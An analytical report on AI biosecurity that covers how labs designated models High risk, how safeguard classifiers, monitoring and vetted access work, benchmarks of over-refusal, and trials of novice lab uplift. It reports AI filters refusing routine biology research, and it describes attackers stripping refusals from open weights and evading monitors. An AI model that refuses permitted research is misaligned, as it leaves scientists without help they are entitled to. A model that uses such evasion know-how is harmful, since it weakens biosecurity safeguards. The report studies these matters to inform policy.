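In the same month as GPT-5, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI cannot monitor how people use these models or take them back, and a determined user can remove their refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how capable a well-resourced attacker could make the larger model.

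In its worst-case form, gpt-oss-120b scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge questions and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was good at long written answers but far worse than human experts at debugging protocols, which had also been its weakest area relative to experts in early experiments. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in the model's training, but this did not substantially affect its biology scores.

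OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for release. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the worst-case version did not reach High. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, so the release would not advance the frontier much.

Comparing gpt-oss with other open models has the weakness that OpenAI had pointed out a few weeks earlier with ChatGPT agent. If a developer can justify each open model by its similarity to the last, the series can cross the threshold without anyone deciding that it should. Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well as the risk that each release adds, because a series of open-weight releases could otherwise reach High or even Critical without any clear jump. OpenAI treated accumulated small gains as a reason to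 designate ChatGPT agent High, but for gpt-oss it treated them only as a future concern.

The Safety Advisory Group's finding is an absolute judgement, which avoids that problem. But much of the published support for it compares the worst-case model with o3. The worst-case model mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. OpenAI had also argued that ChatGPT agent, which was only slightly more capable than o3, might have reached High.

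These positions are compatible if the line lies just above o3. But OpenAI would have had to know quite precisely where the line was to rely on that, and it had never claimed to. Wallace and colleagues describe their results as noisy, with uncertainty of several percentage points on some tests. On SecureBio's question sets, the worst-case gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-thinking both scored about level with o3, yet OpenAI placed gpt-oss-120b below High and treated gpt-5-thinking as High.

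The most likely explanation is that the designation would have had very different consequences for the two models. For gpt-5-thinking, High meant applying safeguards that OpenAI already used for ChatGPT agent. For gpt-oss-120b, it would probably have ruled out release, because the safeguards depend on OpenAI running the model itself. This makes the different treatment understandable, but it is a poor argument about risk. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, OpenAI can strengthen the protections on a hosted version but not on weights that people have already downloaded, so uncertainty about risk should be a stronger reason for caution with open weights.

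OpenAI has a partial defence. It tested for deliberate misuse by a capable attacker, whereas developers of other recent open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-120b advantages that the rival open models did not get, so they were more likely to overstate its lead than to understate it. The model's weakness at debugging protocols is also some reassurance, at least to anyone who thinks a novice would need help with troubleshooting most.

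### Readiness as a reason

gpt-5-thinking showed no gain over o3 that OpenAI could add to the earlier ones. On SecureBio's agent and long-form tasks, its helpful-only version did slightly worse than o3's on two, slightly better on one and almost the same on another. In a task about programming a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, it scored 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22. On a long task about designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, the two models scored 0.825 and 0.830. SecureBio's red-teamers also considered the models broadly similar.

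Organisational readiness is a sensible reason to apply safeguards early. OpenAI's updates to its models after release can make them more capable, and a company that rushes out new protections is likely to make mistakes. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May, when it wanted to find the faults in its ASL-3 measures before it needed them. It would also have been strange for OpenAI to protect ChatGPT agent and then launch its new flagship to a much larger audience without the same precautions.

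But the same reasoning applied to o3. In April OpenAI already expected more capable models soon, and it could have treated o3 as High to prepare for them. The need to prepare is a reason to start early, but it doesn't determine how early, so on its own it cannot explain why one model qualifies as High and an equally capable one does not.

It also makes the label less informative. The High designation for gpt-5-thinking reveals a good deal about OpenAI's plans but little about the model itself, only that OpenAI was not confident enough to place it clearly below the threshold.

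### How others judged the evidence

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the ChatGPT agent decision in stronger terms than the system card used. He said that models in 2024 might have offered only what a search engine could find, but insisted that this was no longer true. He was not certain that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections. In his view, materials are less of an obstacle to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. He argued that the agent could narrow the knowledge gap if released without safeguards. Fortune published his remarks in Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025).

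Barak's comparison with search is directly relevant to the High threshold, and OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline strengthens his argument. But the system card mostly compares models with one another and with experts, and it reports no trial in which some people used the agent and others used a search engine. The closest evidence is the survey of seven experts, who compared the agent with resources they knew. Barak also named laboratory skills as a barrier, and his argument does not show that this barrier has been removed.

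Readers of the press coverage could easily miss the uncertainty. Nolan wrote that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, and only later in the article reported that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this. Fortune and Axios quoted OpenAI staff and no outside biosecurity specialists, so readers got the company's interpretation of its own tests.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) approved of the decision and called it a significant step. It described the designation more carefully, as a belief that there was a *risk* of meaningful help to novices. NTI listed two kinds of misuse that OpenAI had identified: beginners learning to make or use dangerous biological materials, and experts more easily creating, modifying and deploying known threats. Testers of ChatGPT agent found stronger evidence that it could help trained users than that it could help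 beginners, although OpenAI's definition of High refers to beginners.

Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint that developers did not explain why their results indicated safety applies more to OpenAI's April decision on o3. OpenAI published test scores, expert baselines and the Safety Advisory Group's verdict, but did not explain how the group got from the scores to the verdict or what result would have changed it. If the complaint is right, there is reason to think that OpenAI had not ruled out danger in o3 and that the High designation came too late.

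OpenAI came closest to replying in June, when it admitted that its assessments depend on assumptions it cannot easily test. That admission supports treating o3 as High at least as well as it supports leaving it below High. The objection is weaker for ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI was by then arguing that they were safe to release because of safeguards, which need a different kind of evidence, rather than a lack of ability. For gpt-oss-120b, the argument still depended on the capability tests.

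### Later designations

OpenAI has since extended the designation to smaller models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient.

In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, troubleshooting has a much larger part in the decision than it had in 2025. OpenAI hypothesises that learning wet lab skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is one of the main obstacles for a novice, and it uses four tests of those abilities to assess whether a model reaches the High threshold. GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four. OpenAI therefore concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution, and added that further wet lab studies might change this conclusion.

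The case for the 2025 designations would have been weaker by that standard. ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking and o3 all scored below the thresholds that OpenAI now uses for ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge set, so none of them could have passed more than two of the four tests. OpenAI has not made three passes a formal requirement, and its framework allows it to act on less evidence.

OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as right answers complicates the new approach. Without those credits, GPT-6 Astra would have passed two of the four tests. Safety training that makes models refuse more questions also raises their adjusted scores, and a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. Tests scored this way can provide a reason to keep a model that refuses often at High, but they are poorly suited to showing that it belongs below that level. OpenAI could largely avoid the problem by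 testing a helpful-only version, as it did when it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had not reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's wording also varies within the card. In the assessment summary, it writes that GPT-6 Astra "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, but in the detailed section it describes itself as "treating" the model as High. "Reaches" suggests a finding, while "treating" suggests a precaution, and the reasoning in the card supports the precautionary reading.

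The newest models in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were released on 17 November 2026, and both are rated High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds separately from "additional informational assessments".

Turner describes two of the card's new exploratory tests. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can develop new methods in computational biology, which are graded on accuracy and novelty. Both measure skills that a working researcher would value, so they are more relevant to the Critical threshold, which covers help for experts, than to whether a model could help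 a novice fix a failed experiment.

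## Safeguards built against sustained guidance

Anthropic and OpenAI both designed their heightened safeguards expecting that an attacker would need a model's help for weeks or months. Anthropic focused on making that help unreliable over a whole weapons project and did not try to keep every isolated fact from users. OpenAI also tried to keep practical detail out of individual answers, including advice on why an experiment had failed.

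### What Anthropic set out to block

When Anthropic announced the upgrade, it said its ASL-3 measures targeted help with extended, end-to-end work on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, beyond what people could already do without a language model. It did not aim to block single pieces of commonly available information, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent, although it expected its filters to block some occasionally. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company was not trying to block every misuse and wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious".

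The main tools are classifiers, separate AI models that scan the user's messages and Claude's replies in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. Other classifiers check conversations afterwards, and Anthropic removes users who persistently try to defeat the safeguards.

A long project gives these systems more chances to work. Suppose monitoring detects one dangerous question in ten. A person who asks one question has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding detection, but for a person who asks thirty, the chance falls to about 4 per cent (0.9 to the thirtieth power). The real advantage is smaller, because whatever lets someone avoid detection once may keep working. Anthropic therefore worried most about ways around its safeguards that would work across many questions.

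### OpenAI's three categories

In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that detailed step-by-step instructions and wet lab troubleshooting could be risky in the wrong hands. It said it would train its models to give the general public high-level insights that an expert could use, but leave out the detail a novice would need. For example, an expert who is told that a sample has probably degraded knows how to check for this and prevent it next time, while a beginner would have to ask how. The policy relies on the gap in practical know-how between experts and novices, which OpenAI feared a model might close.

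For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI turned this into a classification of biological content. The last two columns show how its July 2025 rules treat each category.

| Category | What it covers | General public | Vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponisation | Help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine | General answer at most | Detailed answer |
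| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly equip someone to run an experiment or obtain materials | General answer | Detailed answer |

"Dual use" means that the same knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends. The term "self-replicating biological agent" could literally include baker's yeast, so the scope of the safeguards depends heavily on what OpenAI counts as meaningful help. OpenAI acknowledged that experts disagree about where the boundaries should lie and said it preferred refusing too much to refusing too little.

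Two automated checks cover all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier detects whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category the response belongs to and whether the user may see it. OpenAI also monitors accounts for misuse, using automated systems and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats. It bans offenders, tries to recognise them if they return under another account, and may inform the police in extreme cases.

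OpenAI tuned the checks to catch dangerous content, accepting some false alarms. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, about 35 per cent of the responses that the reasoning model flagged were safe. That figure does not apply to ordinary use, where examples are easier to classify but dangerous requests are presumably much rarer.

### Access for vetted scientists

A filter that uses only the conversation can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone imitating one. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that developers should verify who is asking, because the same question may be harmless from one person and harmful from another. Without verification, a developer has to refuse some legitimate users or answer some dangerous ones.

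Both companies adopted a version of this idea. From the start of ASL-3, Anthropic let some users with a legitimate business need use models without real-time classifiers restricting the output. Its staff vetted these users manually, checking that their organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had adequate information security. Life-science researchers can now apply for access to advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

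OpenAI was still building its programme when it released ChatGPT agent. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes the model as available worldwide to eligible organisations since September. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists wet-lab troubleshooting among the model's uses. OpenAI now offers approved organisations a kind of help that it had called risky in the wrong hands.

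Vetting also continues after approval. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which cover its mainline models, require an organisation to name someone to watch for threats from its own staff and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A scientific job does not guarantee good intentions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development.

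### The empty gel lane under both policies

The student whose gel showed a ladder but no band of copied DNA could ask either company's model what went wrong. The table shows how the written 2025 policies apply to her question.

| | Anonymous user | Vetted user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under ASL-3 | A full diagnosis, unless a classifier blocks it by mistake | The same diagnosis, with no real-time classifier to interrupt it |
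| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Probably the likely causes and the checks to make, perhaps with less practical detail | A full diagnosis, including what to change |

The answer is clear under Anthropic's policy because a failed teaching experiment has nothing to do with weapons. The question doesn't fit neatly into OpenAI's categories. It is not obviously high-risk, because a copied piece of DNA does not replicate itself. But a useful reply would help the student run an experiment, so it would go beyond the general explanations that OpenAI calls low-risk. OpenAI's training rule against "detailed actionable assistance on dual use topics" would apply only if OpenAI considered a routine gel a dual-use topic, which it probably does not.

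If the DNA came from a dangerous virus, the policies would differ more. Anthropic's classifiers would have to determine whether the exchange contributed to weapons work, which would rarely be clear from a single question about an empty lane. OpenAI would be more likely to treat the exchange as high-risk and give an anonymous user only general advice, while a vetted laboratory could get detailed help.

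### If a short exchange is enough

Anthropic's approach could fail if a non-expert got a complete plan in a short exchange and then worked without the model. Anthropic raised this possibility itself, but argued that someone with weeks or months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from repeated advice.

This is a good reason to expect attackers to want sustained guidance, but it does not show that they would fail without it. Whether they would fail depends on how complete the plan is and how often they run into problems it does not cover.

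The 2025 evidence favoured Anthropic's view. Every plan in Anthropic's planning trial had critical failures, so anyone trying to follow one would have needed further help. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) also expect harmful uses to require repeated exchanges with a model, alternating with results from a physical laboratory, though they did not test this.

But the trial measured only one generation of models. A more capable model might write a plan with fewer errors and explain in advance what to do when each step fails, giving the user much of the troubleshooting help at the start. As models get better at planning, there is less reason to expect users to need sustained guidance, unless the remaining failures are ones nobody can foresee.

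If Anthropic was wrong that attackers need sustained guidance, its filters would still help, because they try to block dangerous content in short conversations as well as long ones. Anthropic expected a significant reduction in risk even then, though with less confidence. Monitoring would lose more of its value, because banning an account in the third week of a project only interrupts someone who still needs advice, and an attacker could have saved a complete plan on the first day. Brief lapses in protection would also matter more, since a few hours of access could be enough. Anthropic committed to watching for evidence about how long an attacker needs access to a model, and to investigating and taking corrective action within 30 days if a change seriously weakened its case.

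OpenAI's policy should hold up better, because keeping each answer general also limits what a person can learn from one conversation. The ChatGPT agent system card reports a relevant test, which compared the agent with search engines to assess the safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability. People without a background in biology took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous biological agents, one with a search engine and no language model, the other with a protected version of ChatGPT agent. On one topic, the average score was 44.7 per cent without ChatGPT agent and 50.5 per cent with it. On the other, it was 37.8 per cent without it and 36.9 per cent with it.

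OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and concluded that there wasn't one. A small benefit remains possible, especially on the first topic. An hour of quiz questions is also much easier to measure than a plan that someone could follow at the bench. Still, the result is some evidence that a protected model gives novices little help in a short session.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's assessment

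In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative soon after the launch, Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card, bringing in outside testers and planning to keep monitoring after release. Teran compared the three categories to a traffic light. Red content is blocked, yellow usually gets a general answer, and green can usually be shared.

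Teran considered the weeks-to-months finding critical to the design because prolonged use makes it feasible to detect an attacker and intervene. By Teran's account, OpenAI looked for patterns of prolonged misuse "instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question". This understates how much OpenAI blocks. Its automated checks examine each answer whether or not the user has asked anything suspicious before, so this part of the design does not depend on the attacker coming back.

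Teran's assessment was favourable but provisional. It relied on OpenAI's description of its system, and Teran said the real test would be how the system performed over the following months. Open questions included how quickly OpenAI could catch a malicious user and how it would vet researchers without shutting out legitimate ones.

Later work gives some reason for a less favourable view, though more of the industry's safeguards in general than of ChatGPT agent's. Wintermute and colleagues gave AI agents 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard and 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. Most systems refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Systems that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting more to the wording of a request than to the biology behind it.

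Another objection is that safeguards on one company's models do little if an attacker can use another's. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models and found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous and dual-use questions. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in ability. If so, a closed model's safeguards protect for only a limited time, unless developers of open models find protections that users cannot remove.

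### The cost to legitimate research

Biologists and the developers' own testers have reported unnecessary refusals since the first High designation. During OpenAI's 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent, red-teamers with relevant doctorates flagged 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious about safe biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, and the company's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* suggests automatically retrying blocked requests on the older Claude Sonnet 4 and reporting mistaken blocks.

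The complaints grew sharper in 2026. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer and one of Wintermute's co-authors, called his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "one of frustration". A doctoral student in immunology reported being limited in half of their work in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is by a researcher who tried ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek while designing a Lassa fever vaccine in response to a call from Nigeria's government. The researcher considers safeguards important but objects that they can also restrict research meant to prevent disease.

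Two benchmarks from 2026 give a better measure of how common the problem is than individual complaints do, but both concentrate on research tasks such as analysing data and designing proteins, and neither isolates requests to explain a failed experiment. Wintermute and colleagues found that systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks, with Anthropic's Opus models the strictest. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had reasoned about the task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4 per cent.

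*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set have the same structure, but one concerns a harmless human protein, one a protein from a more dangerous organism, and one a protein from a toxin or closely regulated pathogen. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. The models that refused most were not the best at distinguishing levels of risk. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked seventh for refusals, while Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than earlier versions and no better at detecting dual-use requests.

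SecureBio is less concerned about over-refusal, which it regards as a minority problem for most generally available models. Almost every model it tested answered almost all of its 144 benign biology questions, and the lowest scorer answered 75 per cent. The models mostly made mistaken refusals on questions close to dangerous topics.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mistake. SecureBio thinks models should refuse a separate set of dual-use research questions from the public and answer them for verified researchers. Much of the work in the other two benchmarks is also dual-use, so a refusal that Weidener and colleagues or LatchBio would see as hindering science might be correct by SecureBio's standard if the user is anonymous. All three sets of results are consistent with models answering students' questions but often not those of working biologists.

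Whether that is acceptable depends on how easily working biologists can get vetted access. OpenAI's main programmes are for organisations, and the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at American universities, whose lead researcher has to apply. The immunology student was using a personal account and could not get access alone. A laboratory in Nigeria would need its institution to have a business agreement with OpenAI. Vetting by institution gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, but it favours scientists at well-resourced organisations over equally legitimate scientists elsewhere.

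Anthropic made its safeguards much broader when it launched Claude Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries and sending them to the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that developing more precise filters first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The Next Web reported in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* that the over-blocking had become a running joke. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed exceptions for benign uses, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent in its tests.

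Most of the improvement was for health and educational questions. Fable 5 still diverted requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. These safeguards were much broader than those of May 2025, which targeted long projects by people who needed sustained guidance. Anthropic now feared that Fable 5 could help sophisticated attackers who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so it blocked whole fields.

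## Whether AI help makes novices better at the bench

When Anthropic and OpenAI designed their safeguards against sustained guidance, hardly anyone had watched novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. In the largest trial so far, held in the summer of 2025, 77 beginners with the best models of the time completed the main set of laboratory tasks no more often than 76 beginners who had only the internet. On computer-based tasks, though, novices with a model have scored more than three times as high as novices without one.

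### Two small pilots

Anthropic ran its own pilot trial in 2024, in which eight people worked on basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which left little room for Claude to improve the results. The pilot is therefore better evidence that beginners can learn simple protocols alone than that Claude does not help them.

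Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a wet lab. Each had two attempts at a three-day task, to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

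| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all the steps at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished all the steps within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better in every row, but the final difference was one person. If the same five people would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would still have put three or more of them in the ChatGPT group half the time. Specialists also briefly helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

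The study's observations are more useful than its scores. While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a nonexistent red button on the equipment. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

### The eight-week trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research non-profit. Some of the funding came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic had been sponsoring a larger follow-up to its own pilot. Kathleen Vogel, who is sceptical about AI-enabled biological weapons, sat on the advisory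 board.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. All took a four-hour course in using language models, and an independent statistician then randomly assigned them to two groups. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not post on them. The AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers. These included two of the releases that had prompted heightened safeguards, Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

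Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, trained them only in safety, and supplied an inventory that mixed the right materials with irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so the product of one was not used in the next. The three core tasks were growing human cells over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. The other two were accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion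 of all three core tasks as the main outcome.

| Task | Internet group (76) | AI group (77) | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
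| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core set. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

Cell culture came closest to showing a benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63 per cent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. This evidence is suggestive rather than firm, because the researchers tested only for a benefit from AI and did not correct for testing several tasks. But the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts.

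The AI group also got further on tasks it did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at every step except the last one in cloning, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed all the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps, which makes the consistent lead weaker evidence. The results do suggest that models were better at helping people start tasks than finish them.

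The results also bear on the dispute about tacit knowledge, because the barrier to novices evidently varies a great deal from one technique to another. People usually learn to keep cells alive and uncontaminated from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group did so without a mentor or a model. Cloning and virus production were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 58.5 per cent of the internet group to succeed at cloning and 42 per cent at virus production, but 18 per cent and 12 per cent did.

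### What the interval excludes

The main result depends on nine people. If one more person had completed the core tasks with AI and one fewer without it, the uplift would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily miss a smaller gap. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 per cent.

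After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers decided to pool all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task of this kind. If the model's assumptions are sound, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

Consider a task that 20 in 100 novices would complete with the internet alone:

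| Uplift | Novices in 100 who would succeed with AI |
|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower limit) | 15 |
| 1.00 (no effect) | 20 |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 28 |
| 2.62 (upper limit) | 52 |

Anything between 15 and 52 successes fits the data reasonably well. That range includes a slight harm, no effect and a doubling, but a tripling is very unlikely. The researchers put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which matches their figures closely, the chance that AI at least doubled success on a typical task is about one in eight.

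The pooled analysis puts the uplift for the whole core sequence at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Small gains on single tasks would multiply if success at each were independent, so AI that made someone 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three tasks would make them nearly three times as likely to succeed at all three. But success is not independent, since capable people tend to do well at several tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, quotes the range for the whole sequence in rounded form.

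The trial is more informative about the large effect that many specialists had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the result. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In the trial, four of the 77 people in the AI group did so, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 13 per cent, well below the forecast.

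The virologists were the furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent. They know the work best, yet they seem to have underestimated how hard it is for a beginner, which is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion in threat models too.

### Larger gains on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several models, mainly from 2025, and others with only the internet. The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

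That figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a ratio of about 3.4. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so 3.4 is the fairer comparison, though it is still much larger.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with no training in biology scored 5.1 per cent without AI models and 27.7 per cent with them. Virologists without AI models scored 22.2 per cent.

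These results warrant some caution. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, though each answered many over two months and alternated between working with and without models. On one set, a long virology design problem, the novices scored slightly lower with models (53.4 per cent) than without them (58.2 per cent). Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper. If they are right, models help with such problems partly by finding the right source, and they help less once the user has it.

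The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar result for written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as people with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Models clearly help novices produce better answers and plans, but the difficulty comes in making the plans work.

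### From a right answer to a working experiment

At the bench, unlike in a written test, the user has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge the model's advice and carry it out. A mistake at any step can keep a correct answer from helping.

A large gain in a model's score can turn into a small gain for its user, because fixing a fault also depends on what the user does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice notices a given fault 70 per cent of the time, describes it well enough 70 per cent of the time, recognises good advice 80 per cent of the time and carries it out properly 70 per cent of the time. With a model that is right in 60 per cent of cases, the novice fixes the fault about 16 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7). A model that is right in 90 per cent of cases raises this to about 25 per cent, and a perfect one raises it only to about 27 per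 cent. This calculation doesn't account for repeated attempts, and a better model might also help with the other steps, for example by asking what the user has left out.

What participants did in the trials fits this picture, though it doesn't allow anyone to put a figure on each step.

A photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to describe a failed experiment, yet 40 per cent of the AI group in the eight-week trial apparently never uploaded an image. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. People in the group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so they were not ignoring the models.

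Novices had trouble judging the AI's advice on cloning. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices discovered these errors only when the experiment failed, if at all. The AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but did not arrive at the correct request any sooner.

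On the computer-based tasks, novices trusted the models too little. The best model working alone scored 49.2 per cent on SecureBio's molecular biology test, but novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Trusting the models would have helped on these questions but did harm in cloning, and telling the two situations apart takes some of the expertise that novices lack.

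Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource for carrying out the work, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may be a better way than reading to learn sterile technique or how to recognise healthy cells by eye. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

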